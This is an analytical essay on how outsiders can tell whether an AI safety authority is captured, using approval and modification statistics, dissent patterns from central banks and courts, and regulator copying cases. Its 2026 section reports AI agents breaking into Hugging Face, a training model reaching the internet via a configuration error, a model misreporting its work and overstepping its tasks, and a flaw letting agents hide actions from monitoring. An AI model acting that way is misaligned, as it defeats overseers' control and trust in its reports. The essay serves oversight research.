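A safety authority resembles the surveillance court in some respects. It works largely in private and hears mostly from one applicant, which comes back again and again. But Clarke's argument applies to it only in part. His assumption about costs amounts to saying that an applicant files when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of approval, V is what approval is worth and c is the cost of filing, including embarrassment. For a routine wiretap, V may be modest. For a finished frontier model it could be billions of dollars, and a laboratory would then submit the model even if it thought the odds were poor. The joint laboratory has also had only 24 decisions from which to learn the authority's standard, so it should misjudge that standard now and then. If the authority's staff never told anyone in advance what would pass, two years without a refusal would be quite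 surprising.

How surprising 24 approvals in a row would be depends on the refusal rate one would expect. If the authority refuses each proposal with probability r, the chance of 24 straight approvals is (1 − r)²⁴. This falls to 5% when r is about 12%, so 12% is the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate. The record rules out an authority that refuses one proposal in five, but not one that refuses one in ten or never refuses any.

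The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the authority is captured than if it is independent. Suppose a captured authority would refuse 1% of proposals, perhaps because even its sponsors dislike a few. The table compares it with three independent authorities that receive different proportions of bad proposals.

| Refusal rate if independent | Chance of 24 approvals if independent | Chance of 24 approvals if captured | Likelihood ratio |
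|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 79% | 9.8 |
| 5% | 29% | 79% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 62% | 79% | 1.3 |

The top row describes an authority that gives no hints before a vote. The bottom row describes one whose staff talk to the laboratory's teams early, so that the teams fix or drop most bad proposals before they submit anything. A journalist can't observe these conversations, so her estimate of the chance of capture depends on what she assumes about them. If she started at one in four, the same 24 approvals should raise her estimate to 77% on the assumptions in the top row, but only to 30% on those in the bottom row.

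More approvals would add little evidence. With early consultation, reaching a ratio of 9.8 would take about 225 approvals in a row, or nearly 19 years at 12 decisions a year. The 24 approvals may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests. If they cover only eight models, each reviewed for training, internal use and release, and the authority's attitude to a model never changed between stages, then they amount to only eight decisions, and even the ratio in the top row would fall to about 2.1.

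A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval. If the authority had refused just one of the 24 proposals, the evidence would slightly favour independence, by a factor of 1.1, under the assumptions in the top row. This holds only if the refusal stopped a project that somebody powerful wanted and was not staged for show.

### Counting what happens before the vote

Early consultation makes refusals rare whether an authority is independent or captured, so outsiders can't use the refusal rate to tell which it is. Consultation shouldn't make changes rare, though, because its purpose is to get bad proposals changed. The modification rate is therefore usually more informative than the approval rate. It is the share of proposals whose substance changes before approval because of the authority's review.

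Suppose an independent authority would get 25% of proposals changed, roughly the surveillance court's figure, and a captured one 5%. If the joint laboratory changed 6 of its 24 proposals because of the review, that would be about 220 times more probable if the authority were independent than if it were captured. If the laboratory changed none, that would be about 290 times more probable if the authority were captured. The two rates are invented, and a captured authority could raise its own by asking for many trivial changes. Rewording a risk assessment is therefore weak evidence of independence. Rerunning a failed test, removing the model's internet access or cutting the list of customers is stronger evidence, because such changes usually delay the laboratory or cost it money.

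To calculate a modification rate, somebody has to know what the proposal looked like before the authority touched it. The final submission is too late, because by then the team has already made the changes. The log should start when a team first contacts the authority's staff, and it should contain:

- an identifier that stays with the proposal even if the team renames or splits it
- a copy of the first version, which nobody can edit afterwards
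- the staff's questions and preliminary views, with dates
- each later version, with a note of what changed and who asked for it
- the outcome, including withdrawal, with the reason as the team and the authority's staff each understood it

Tracking the drafts of a safety proposal would add paperwork, but a laboratory may already have some of the tools to do it. OpenAI now runs a central system called Control Room, which gives every research task its own identifier. According to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, published by the Russian outlet The Insider, any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. A company that can track individual experiments could presumably track drafts too.

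Withdrawn proposals belong in the count because a withdrawal is often a refusal without a vote. Suppose the joint laboratory's teams brought 32 proposals to the authority's staff in those two years. They withdrew three for reasons unrelated to safety and five because the staff told them the evidence was too weak. They submitted the other 24, seven of them after substantive changes, and the authority approved them all. The approval rate is still 100%, but if we exclude the three unrelated withdrawals, the review stopped five of 29 proposals (17%) and changed seven (24%). Even an ethics board that rejected one proposal in 356 might have been strict if researchers had quietly withdrawn enough of the others.

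Withdrawals can also conceal capture. If all five withdrawn proposals came from the same member state, the staff may have been protecting a rival's programme. No log can include the proposals that researchers never drafted because they knew the authority would disapprove.

The log should also record what happened and leave classification until later. A commenter on emptywheel's post, who claimed to have applied for at least 139 warrants and wiretaps as a prosecutor, said it was hard to tell what counted as a denial. One judge would say that an application was close but needed more detail. Another declined to sign, said he was not a fair standard, and sent the prosecutor to a colleague down the hall. The commenter reported what had happened, left others to classify it, and thought it possible that nobody had ever recorded any of the applications as denied. An anonymous comment is weak evidence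 about American courts, but any office that has to turn conversations into statistics would face the same problem.

### Who stopped what in 2026

The halt rate counts only the proposals or running activities that the authority itself stops or delays. Such halts look like evidence of the authority's independence because each one is a loss for the laboratory. OpenAI stopped a great deal in 2026, but it is hard to tell whether any of it belongs in the halt rate.

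After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

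Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week training pause and said a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

The next pause came in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

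During that pause the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, so the company may have stopped only the release.

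The written rules are clearer than the record of decisions made under them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accordingly presented the August slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

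The committee may have had some part in this, because it oversees decisions made under the framework. The framework refers to halting development, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements and let some Astra training continue. That would comply with the framework if the company had already specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders don't know who judged that it had, or whether the committee agreed.

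OpenAI's public statements don't identify who decided that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed the bar. The August announcements again use only "we", and the explanation for shelving the model from Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, doesn't identify the decision-maker either. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported simply that OpenAI "has chosen not to release" the model. In November OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, but it didn't say whether this one was.

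Emergencies are the only case in which OpenAI specifies who must act. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A monitoring model can also trigger a stop by itself through Control Room. These arrangements are sensible, but the stops come from staff or software, so they wouldn't count towards the committee's halt rate.

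An outsider can judge what a halt shows about an authority only by knowing who wanted the work to continue and who stopped it.

**Halts by management** are evidence about management's priorities. In the clearest recent example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would postpone the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, because it wanted stronger safeguards first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his statement that no safety incident had caused the delay. The decision suggests that Anthropic's management is willing to give up some speed, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the training if Amodei had wanted to go ahead.

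On the public evidence, the GPT-6.1 Astra decision also looks like a halt by management. OpenAI probably gave something up by halting the model, because the company had designed it to handle more complex tasks with less human help. But customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so the commercial case for release may have been weaker than it looks. Shelving a flawed product is responsible, but it may also be in management's own interest.

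**Halts forced by an incident** reveal even less about independence. Once a company's agents have broken into someone else's systems, its management, investors and lawyers all have reasons to stop. Even a thoroughly captured authority would stop, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The decision to restart is more informative, because by then the pressure is to resume. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its own strongest models to attack its new defences.

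Outside checks were less complete. In a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. None of these accounts establishes whether the Safety and Security Committee had to approve the restart.

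**Halts against management's wishes** are the ones that count. To recognise one, outsiders would need a dated request from management to go ahead, the authority's refusal, and evidence that the laboratory obeyed. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's committee has ever imposed such a halt. It may still have done so, because Clarke's selection effect applies to halts as well. If the committee had told Jain's team in September that it would not accept GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company had itself then withdrawn the model, the public would have read the same statement.

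## Dissent: how often, by whom and in whose favour

An authority that never refuses a proposal may still have members who wanted to refuse one. The joint laboratory's votes might reveal such dissent, which its approval rate can't. Suppose an official leaks the tallies of the 24 approvals, and every vote was seven to nil. The critic will find this more suspicious than the approvals alone, thinking that seven people from seven countries would surely disagree now and then.

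### What unanimity shows

The critic can put a number on this suspicion. If each of the seven members objected to 10% of proposals, independently of the others, the chance of one unanimous approval would be

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

and the chance of 24 in a row would be about 2 in 100 million.

The critic assumes that members object to 10% of proposals and that they vote independently. With a probability this small, at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Members may object far less often, since 168 yes votes in a row are compatible with independent members who each object up to about 1.8% of the time. If they do have doubts about one proposal in ten, their votes must depend on one another, though this dependence need not come from capture.

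All seven members read the same evidence, so their objections may coincide. Suppose nine proposals in ten are so plainly good that nobody objects, and the tenth has a flaw so obvious that everybody does. Each member still objects to 10% of proposals, but the chance of 24 unanimous approvals is now 8%, even without pressure on anyone.

Discussion has a similar effect. A member who finds a flaw tells the others, the laboratory fixes it, and all seven then vote yes. A committee may also have a norm of consensus, so that members argue for a week and then vote together. Where silence counts as consent, a proposal that several members dislike can pass without a recorded objection. A careful authority and a captured one could therefore both produce 24 unanimous votes, and the figure of 2 in 100 million doesn't help tell them apart.

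Dependence does reduce the value of having seven members. A common approximation for the number of independent opinions on a committee is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between any two members' judgements. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance of their error by n, but correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, seven members are worth 7/4, or 1.75 independent opinions. Doubling the authority to 14 members would raise this only to 1.87, and no number of extra seats could take it past two. Lowering ρ to 0.1 would give the original seven members 4.4 opinions. Letting a few delegates commission their own tests could therefore help more than adding delegates who read the same file.

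The formula assumes that every pair of members is equally correlated, which is unlikely to be true. How far their mistakes coincide also matters, because two members who both spot a real flaw should agree. Nobody could estimate ρ from 24 unanimous votes, since the votes never vary.

Past a certain point, more agreement can be a reason for less confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. When the first few choose the same man, he is more likely to be guilty. But witnesses make mistakes, so when a great many choose him unanimously, a biased line-up becomes a better explanation than every witness having remembered correctly.

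The same thing can happen on a safety authority. Suppose half of all proposals are safe, and honest members, who judge independently, each approve 90% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that somebody has arranged the vote so that everyone approves whatever the evidence. The chance that a unanimously approved proposal is safe then rises with the size of the committee, but only up to six members:

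| Members, all of whom approve | Chance that the proposal is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 12 | 86% |
| 20 | 77% |

On the same assumptions, a seven-to-nil vote means a 91% chance that the proposal is safe, while a six-to-one vote means 96%. The lone objection is mild evidence against the proposal but strong evidence that nobody arranged the vote. The six-to-one vote loses this advantage if whoever arranges votes also arranges a token objection. The advantage also shrinks if honest members usually agree because they share the same evidence.

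### Why experts hide their disagreements

Members may also present a united front to protect their own reputations. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee that decides on a project for the public. Its members start with the same estimate of the project's value, and each has private information about its consequences. They care about the project's value but also want outsiders to consider them well informed. They exchange their information and then vote.

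A public split is embarrassing because well-informed experts should tend to reach the same answer. Suppose half of all experts always get the answer right and the other half toss a coin. Before two experts report, an outsider gives each a 50% chance of being well informed. That chance rises to 60% if they agree and falls to 33% if they disagree, since disagreement means at least one was guessing and the outsider can't tell which. So both gain by settling the matter in private and announcing a single view, even if neither has anything to fear from a laboratory or a government.

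In the model, concern for reputation also makes the unconventional decision more attractive, because a committee that goes against expectations looks well informed. If everybody expects the authority to approve, members who want to look clever should be tempted to refuse. Concern for reputation can therefore explain why outsiders see no disagreement, but it doesn't obviously explain why all 24 decisions were approvals.

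Visser and Swank also found that members manipulate their information when their preferences differ considerably from those of the member with the decisive vote. On a safety authority that requires unanimity, that member is the delegate most reluctant to approve. The others would then have a reason to play down bad test results in front of her, so a veto that looks like a strong safeguard could make the discussion she relies on less honest. The best voting rule in the model balances honest exchange against having a decisive voter whose interests are close to the public's.

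### What members say and how they vote

The best evidence on hidden disagreement comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. The committee publishes nearly complete transcripts after five years, so researchers can compare what members said with how they voted.

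*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compares what voting members said with how they voted at meetings between 1989 and 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. In the corrected figures, members spoke against his proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes. The real gap is probably wider, because the official vote also covered the committee's "bias", a signal about its next move, and voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed bias 19% of the time.

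Meade suggests several reasons, none of which is capture, why a member might object aloud and then vote yes. The disagreement may be too small to justify a formal dissent. Members may think that frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or that they should support a chair who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also speak up to influence the next decision. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found a much larger gap, with dissent rates of 40% in private conference and 9% in published decisions.

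Members without a vote objected 19.3% of the time to the interest rate Greenspan proposed, more often than voters did. Not having a vote may have made them freer to object, but the non-voters were all regional presidents, while the voters included the Washington governors, so part of the difference may come from the kind of member.

Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied a longer period, 1976 to 2018, in which 6.93% of votes were against the decision. They trained a language model on 3,950 pairs of transcripts and votes. The model compares what each member said with what the chair said and predicts whether the member dissented. A member who sounds like a dissenter but votes yes is a case of "hidden dissent". In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed warned about inflation and argued for tighter policy, then voted to leave rates alone.

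Hidden dissent was common. It rose when inflation rose or unemployment fell, and it tracked economic conditions more consistently than the votes did. A member who talks like a dissenter may simply have changed her mind before the vote, so the method can't prove that she hid her dissent. But anyone with access to a safety authority's minutes could similarly check whether members voice more doubts when the test results are worse. If they do, they are at least responding to the evidence, even if every vote is unanimous. If they praise weak and strong evidence alike, the unanimity is more worrying.

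*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) finds that the Fed's decisions have also followed the chair's preference more closely than any other member's. That could mean the chair dominates the committee, or that a good chair proposes what the others will accept. A laboratory director whose proposals always pass could likewise say they propose what others will accept, as could the government's lawyers before the surveillance court.

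### What happens when the debate becomes public

A parliament that suspects the authority of hiding its disagreements might demand its transcripts. The Fed faced such a demand in 1993. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members of its rate-setting committee believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

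The change came from outside and surprised the members, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled members who care about their careers and tested the model on what members said before and after the change. An earlier version of the paper reported that publication altered members' incentives to voice dissent about both interest rates and the bias. Members became less willing to disagree with the chair.

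Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, object that in a simple before-and-after comparison, changes in the economy can look like effects of publication. They therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy, but newer members should have reacted more strongly to publication because they had more reputation still to build. The study covered all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan, from August 1987 to January 2006. It used an algorithm to sort by topic the nearly four million words of the two main policy discussions.

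After 1993, meetings became less interactive and more scripted. In the first part of the meeting, where members present their reading of the economy, the newer members began to use more numbers and cover more topics, which suggests that they prepared harder. In the second part, where the chair speaks first and members respond to his proposal, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had said years earlier that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

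Hansen and colleagues weighed the gain in preparation against the loss of open disagreement by measuring whose topics other members took up later. The newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. They conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is encouraging, but the study measured influence over the conversation, not whether the committee set better interest rates.

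Members may also move the real argument to private meetings beforehand, as *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) predicts experts will do when they must publish transcripts. The Fed's rules make this hard for the whole committee, but one former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such visits explain their results, because the results are stronger for the regional presidents alone, who worked away from Washington.

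If the joint laboratory's authority started to publish transcripts and recorded objections then fell, that would be poor evidence of capture. Newer delegates might be keeping quiet to protect their careers, or the delegates might have argued in private before the meeting. Each delegate could write down a judgement before the discussion and seal it until after the decision. Auditors could then see how often delegates changed their minds, and whose views they moved towards.

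### When a dissent carries information

Studies of company boards in China suggest that ambitious people are more likely to dissent, although the Fed evidence might suggest the opposite. Listed Chinese companies have to disclose how individual independent directors vote. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, compared directors who voted on the same proposals on the same board between 2004 and 2012, so differences in dissent couldn't be due to some directors facing worse proposals. Directors with more at stake in their future careers were more likely to dissent. Those who dissented went on to gain more directorships and faced a lower risk of sanctions from regulators.

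The difference is probably due to who controls the next job. A Chinese director who objects to a bad deal shows other companies and the regulator that she is careful, while a newcomer at the Fed who opposes the chair may mainly annoy colleagues. The effect of ambition on delegates to the joint laboratory therefore depends on where they go afterwards. If most return to the ministry that sent them, ambition will make them obedient to it, but it might make them more willing to object if they go on to universities or independent testing bodies.

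Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, also studied Chinese companies and found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chairman who had appointed them left, or when they were about to leave the board themselves. Some of their earlier silence was therefore probably loyalty or caution. An outsider could look for the same pattern in a safety authority. A delegate who approves everything for three years and then objects twice in her last two months may have met two bad proposals, or she may have finally felt free to say what she thought. If several departing delegates do this, chance is a poor explanation.

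The Chinese studies also show why a dissent can be useful even when it doesn't block a decision. Jiang and her co-authors found that dissent improved how companies were run mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators reacted to it. Outsiders can react only to objections they hear about, so a safety authority that keeps its votes secret loses most of this benefit.

### Whose side the dissenters take

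If several members object, outsiders can ask whom the objections help. International courts are the closest comparison to a panel of state nominees. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between countries, has 15 judges with renewable nine-year terms. A country that appears before the court without a judge of its own nationality may appoint one for the case.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2004) examined the 56 cases in which the judges voted on questions of substance. The table shows how often judges backed the applicant, which brings the case, and the respondent, which defends it.

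| Judge's tie to that party | Votes for the applicant | Votes for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| National of the party | 15 of 18 (83%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Appointed by the party for the case | 57 of 63 (90%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
| No such tie | 656 of 1,356 (48%) | 638 of 1,358 (47%) |

This method is useful because nobody has to know which country deserved to win. An impartial judge from France can disagree with an impartial judge from Japan, but she shouldn't favour France more than he does. The method therefore avoids much of Engstrom's objection that we can't recognise a departure from the public interest without first agreeing what the public interest is. Posner and de Figueiredo concede that the court may hear only the hardest disputes, because countries settle the easy ones, and that politics could matter more where the law is unclear, but they don't think this is likely to explain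 their results.

The bias can arise without anyone giving the judges orders. A judge may identify with her country, or want its support for reappointment. Governments also choose nominees who already share their outlook. A government that wants a compliant delegate on a safety authority could choose one the same way, and investigators would then find no instructions in the delegate's telephone records.

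The judges may also try to hide their bias. An applicant usually has to win every issue in a case, while a respondent may need to win only one, such as whether the court has jurisdiction. Judges from a respondent's country backed it in 85% of cases but on only 80% of individual issues, as if they gave it the win it needed and conceded some other issues. Judges from an applicant's country showed the reverse pattern, backing it in 77% of cases and on 85% of issues. This is only a small clue, as Posner and de Figueiredo say. But a delegate who wanted to approve her country's model while looking strict could likewise object to several minor points and let the decisive one pass.

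Home bias may not change many results at the International Court of Justice. When both countries have a judge, the two votes tend to cancel out and leave about 13 others to decide, so the impartiality of those others matters more. In the working paper, those judges favoured countries that resembled their own in wealth and political system about 70% to 80% of the time. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005), the published version, kept the strong finding on wealth but presented the finding on political systems as weaker.

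Later studies found similar patterns. Ma and Guo's *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* found strong evidence of home bias in cases from 2005 to 2016. Dyevre (2025) compared judges' positions in all the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 with their governments' positions in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along similar lines to their governments, mainly between pro-Western and anti-Western positions. Because the study leaves out unanimous votes, it doesn't show how often politics affects the court's decisions.

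Findings from the European Court of Human Rights are more hopeful. *The Impartiality of International Judges* (Voeten, 2008) studied dissents there and found no evidence that judges systematically favoured cultural or geopolitical allies. It found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, but judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to find violations by theirs. Most disagreement came from different views about how far the court should defer to states.

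National nominees can therefore be fairly impartial, and job security may be part of the reason. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) notes that constitutional scholars commonly assume judges with non-renewable terms are more independent. But appointments can matter as much as votes. *Impartiality*, a study of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, describes how the United States politicised appointments there, arguably until the body nearly broke down. If a government in the joint laboratory replaced its delegate soon after she objected to its favourite model, it would deserve suspicion even if every remaining vote looked normal.

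### Applying the test to seven delegates

To repeat the analysis at the joint laboratory, somebody would have to record before each vote which state most wanted the proposal, then compare the vote of that state's delegate with those of the other six. If there were one such state for each of the 24 proposals, there would be 24 "home" votes and 144 others. But all 168 votes were yes, so the comparison would show no difference however biased the delegates were.

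Even with some objections, the test would take a long time, because delegates who approve nearly everything can hardly approve their own country's models more often. Home bias is easier to detect among judges, since those with no tie to a country back it only about half the time. Suppose delegates never object to their own country's proposals. The table shows how many home votes it would take before chance became an unlikely explanation (a probability below 5%), even if we knew exactly how often the other delegates objected.

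| How often other delegates object | Home votes needed | Years at 12 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 59 | 4.9 |
| 2% | 149 | 12.4 |

These figures pool all seven delegates. Showing that one particular delegate was biased would take seven times as long, or about 17 years in the top row, and she would probably retire before then. An analyst who looks for traded votes by testing all 21 pairs of delegates at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

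The comparison with the court also fails if all seven states want the same model. Every delegate is then like a judge whose own country is before the court, with no disinterested colleagues for comparison. A sponsor at the laboratory faces no opponent with a judge of its own unless a rival state objects.

With so few cases, outsiders would learn more from whose model each objection opposes than from statistics. A delegate who objects to her own government's favourite model probably suffers for it, so her objection is strong evidence that she is independent of that government. An objection to a rival's model is much weaker evidence, because a careful delegate and an obstructive one could both make it. Posner and de Figueiredo likewise suggest that a country may take a judgment more seriously when its own judge has voted against the country. But they add that judges might occasionally vote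 against their own countries just to seem impartial.

Influence by the laboratory's management would leave a different pattern from influence by a government. A government mainly influences its own delegate, which creates differences between delegates. Management can influence all seven at once, by choosing which tests they see or by persuading the chair, so there may be no differences to find. *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* points out that judges influence one another when they deliberate and that professional staff can significantly affect an international court's decisions. If management controls the authority's staff, it may not need to influence any delegate directly, and the votes won't show what the staff thought.

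An investigator who suspects management should therefore compare proposals instead of nationalities. The authority might question routine projects closely but approve the director's flagship models in one short meeting, although the evidence for them is no better. If all seven delegates question the same models less closely, national loyalty is an unlikely explanation. The investigator could also compare delegates who bring their own technical advisers with those who depend on the laboratory's briefings. If only the first group raises doubts about the flagship models, the investigator should check the briefings first.

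## Published reasoning

Genuine agreement differs from captured assent in how the delegates would have decided if the evidence had been different. A unanimous vote shows only how the seven delegates decided on the evidence they had, but outsiders may learn the rest if the authority also publishes its reasons.

Specific published reasons are awkward for a captured authority because they limit what it can approve later. Suppose the authority writes that it approved a model because outside testers spent 200 hours trying to break its safeguards and failed. Readers can infer that it would have refused, or at least hesitated, if the testers had succeeded. If testers then break the next model's safeguards in six hours and the authority approves that model too, it will need a different reason, and readers will notice the change. If it had written only that the evidence was "satisfactory", it could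 have approved both models without contradicting itself.

### A reader's checklist

Five questions help to tell a specific justification from an empty one:

1. Did the authority state its standard before it saw the results? If it chose the standard afterwards, it could have chosen one that the model happened to pass.
2. Does it name the strongest evidence against approval? Answering weak objections is easy and proves little.
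3. Does it say what result would have made it refuse?
4. Do its conditions have dates, and does somebody check that the laboratory has met them?
5. Does it answer the objections that its own members and staff raised?

The third question matters most, because the authority answers it by stating what would have changed its decision. A number is best here, because an authority that writes "We would have refused if the testers had found serious problems" can decide later what counts as serious.

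Outsiders can check the first four from published documents, but for the fifth they need to know what people inside objected to. An auditor who can read the minutes could confirm, without revealing who objected, that the published reasons include the main objections. Poor answers are weaker evidence than good ones, since an honest authority may write badly or have lawyers who remove anything definite.

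### Reports that repeated the applicant

American nuclear reactors start with a 40-year licence, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew for another 20 years. By April 2007 it had approved renewals for 48 of the country's 104 reactors. None of those renewals had gone through a hearing, so outsiders depended heavily on what the NRC's staff wrote. The agency's inspector general compared the staff's reports with the plant owners' applications.

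The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) examined how NRC staff had handled "operating experience", a plant's own record of what had worn out and how the owner had dealt with it. The auditors chose 13 applications and 11 programmes for managing ageing parts, such as checking pipes for corrosion. They rated the resulting 458 passages from NRC reports by how much independent work each showed.

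| What the passage contained | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The staff's own method and independent support for their conclusion | 11 | 2.4% |
| Text identical or nearly identical to the application | 191 | 41.7% |
| Other reliance on what the applicant had supplied | 97 | 21.2% |
| No method, or no specific support for the conclusion | 159 | 34.7% |

The inspector general's headline figure, that about 76% of the passages contained no substantive comment from the NRC, combines the second and fourth rows.

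In its report on the Millstone plant, for example, the NRC team wrote that it had reviewed the operating experience of a corrosion programme, but didn't say what it had looked at. The next sentence, which credited the programme with reducing the number of replacements, came almost word for word from the owner's application. In a passage on the D.C. Cook plant, the staff changed "Calvert Cliffs" to "another nuclear power plant" and kept nearly everything else.

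Some of this was less deceptive than it sounds. In three of the four further examples in the auditors' appendix, including the one about D.C. Cook, the staff had introduced the passage with words such as "the applicant states", so a careful reader could have told where at least part of the text came from.

The staff also had an innocent explanation. The NRC publishes a guide to ageing in reactors, and an owner whose programme follows the guide may copy its wording into the application. If the staff then copy the application, they are repeating their own agency's text. Managers had also forbidden the review teams to take the owner's documents away from the plant, so the staff had to write from notes and memory, and the application may have been the best text they had.

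The inspector general accepted that the staff might have done independent work without describing it. But the auditors' interviews with more than 50 people made the copying look worse. Most members of the review teams did not verify operating experience independently, and they generally didn't search the owners' databases of faults and repairs, so they couldn't discover what the owners had left out of their applications. One reviewer thought the owner was responsible for telling the NRC about anything unusual at its plant.

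Both sides in the dispute that followed overstated their case. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, claimed that the staff had failed to verify safety information in over 70% of the audited renewals. But the 76% was a share of passages, not of renewals, and the auditors had rated what the staff wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what the staff checked. Adler, Baty and Roth (2008), in *NRC Staff Answer to Petition for Suspension of License Renewal Reviews*, argued for the staff that the auditors had recommended only better documentation and that the audit showed no threat to public safety. But the auditors had also recommended requirements for how deeply the staff should examine operating experience. NRC managers, who accepted seven of the eight recommendations, had agreed to this one the previous October.

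The Vermont Department of Public Service (2008), which was waiting for the report on a plant in its own state, asked the NRC staff to mark every passage they quoted from the application and give a separate basis for their own conclusions. It pointed out that the NRC's rules kept many safety questions out of public hearings and left them to the staff, so people in Vermont had no other way to find out how well anyone had examined them. An AI safety authority could adopt the same rule with almost no extra work.

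### The glyphosate dispute

A similar argument arose in Europe over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) prepared the health assessment behind the European Union's 2017 decision to renew the chemical's approval. In 2019, working on behalf of members of the European Parliament, Stefan Weber, an Austrian plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at an environmental group, compared the BfR's text with the renewal application. They classed 50.1% of the chapters on published health studies as plagiarism.

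The BfR rejected the accusation. It said that assessors in these procedures customarily reuse passages from an applicant's documents after checking them, and that its conclusions were its own.

That reply is reasonable for much of the text. If a study exposed 50 rats to a chemical for two years, an applicant and a regulator will describe it in much the same way, and the regulator gains nothing by rewording the description. But the public pays the regulator to judge independently whether the study is reliable. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden's most damaging claim was that the BfR had copied the applicants' explanation of how they judged published studies and presented it as its own approach. Even that doesn't prove nobody at the BfR checked the studies, since an assessor can examine a method, agree with it and copy it out.

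An overlap percentage therefore needs to be read alongside the number of times the reviewer corrected the applicant. If the reviewer overruled the applicant on 30 studies and copied its text on 200, the copied passages probably survived some scrutiny. If it copied all 230, there is much less reason to think so.

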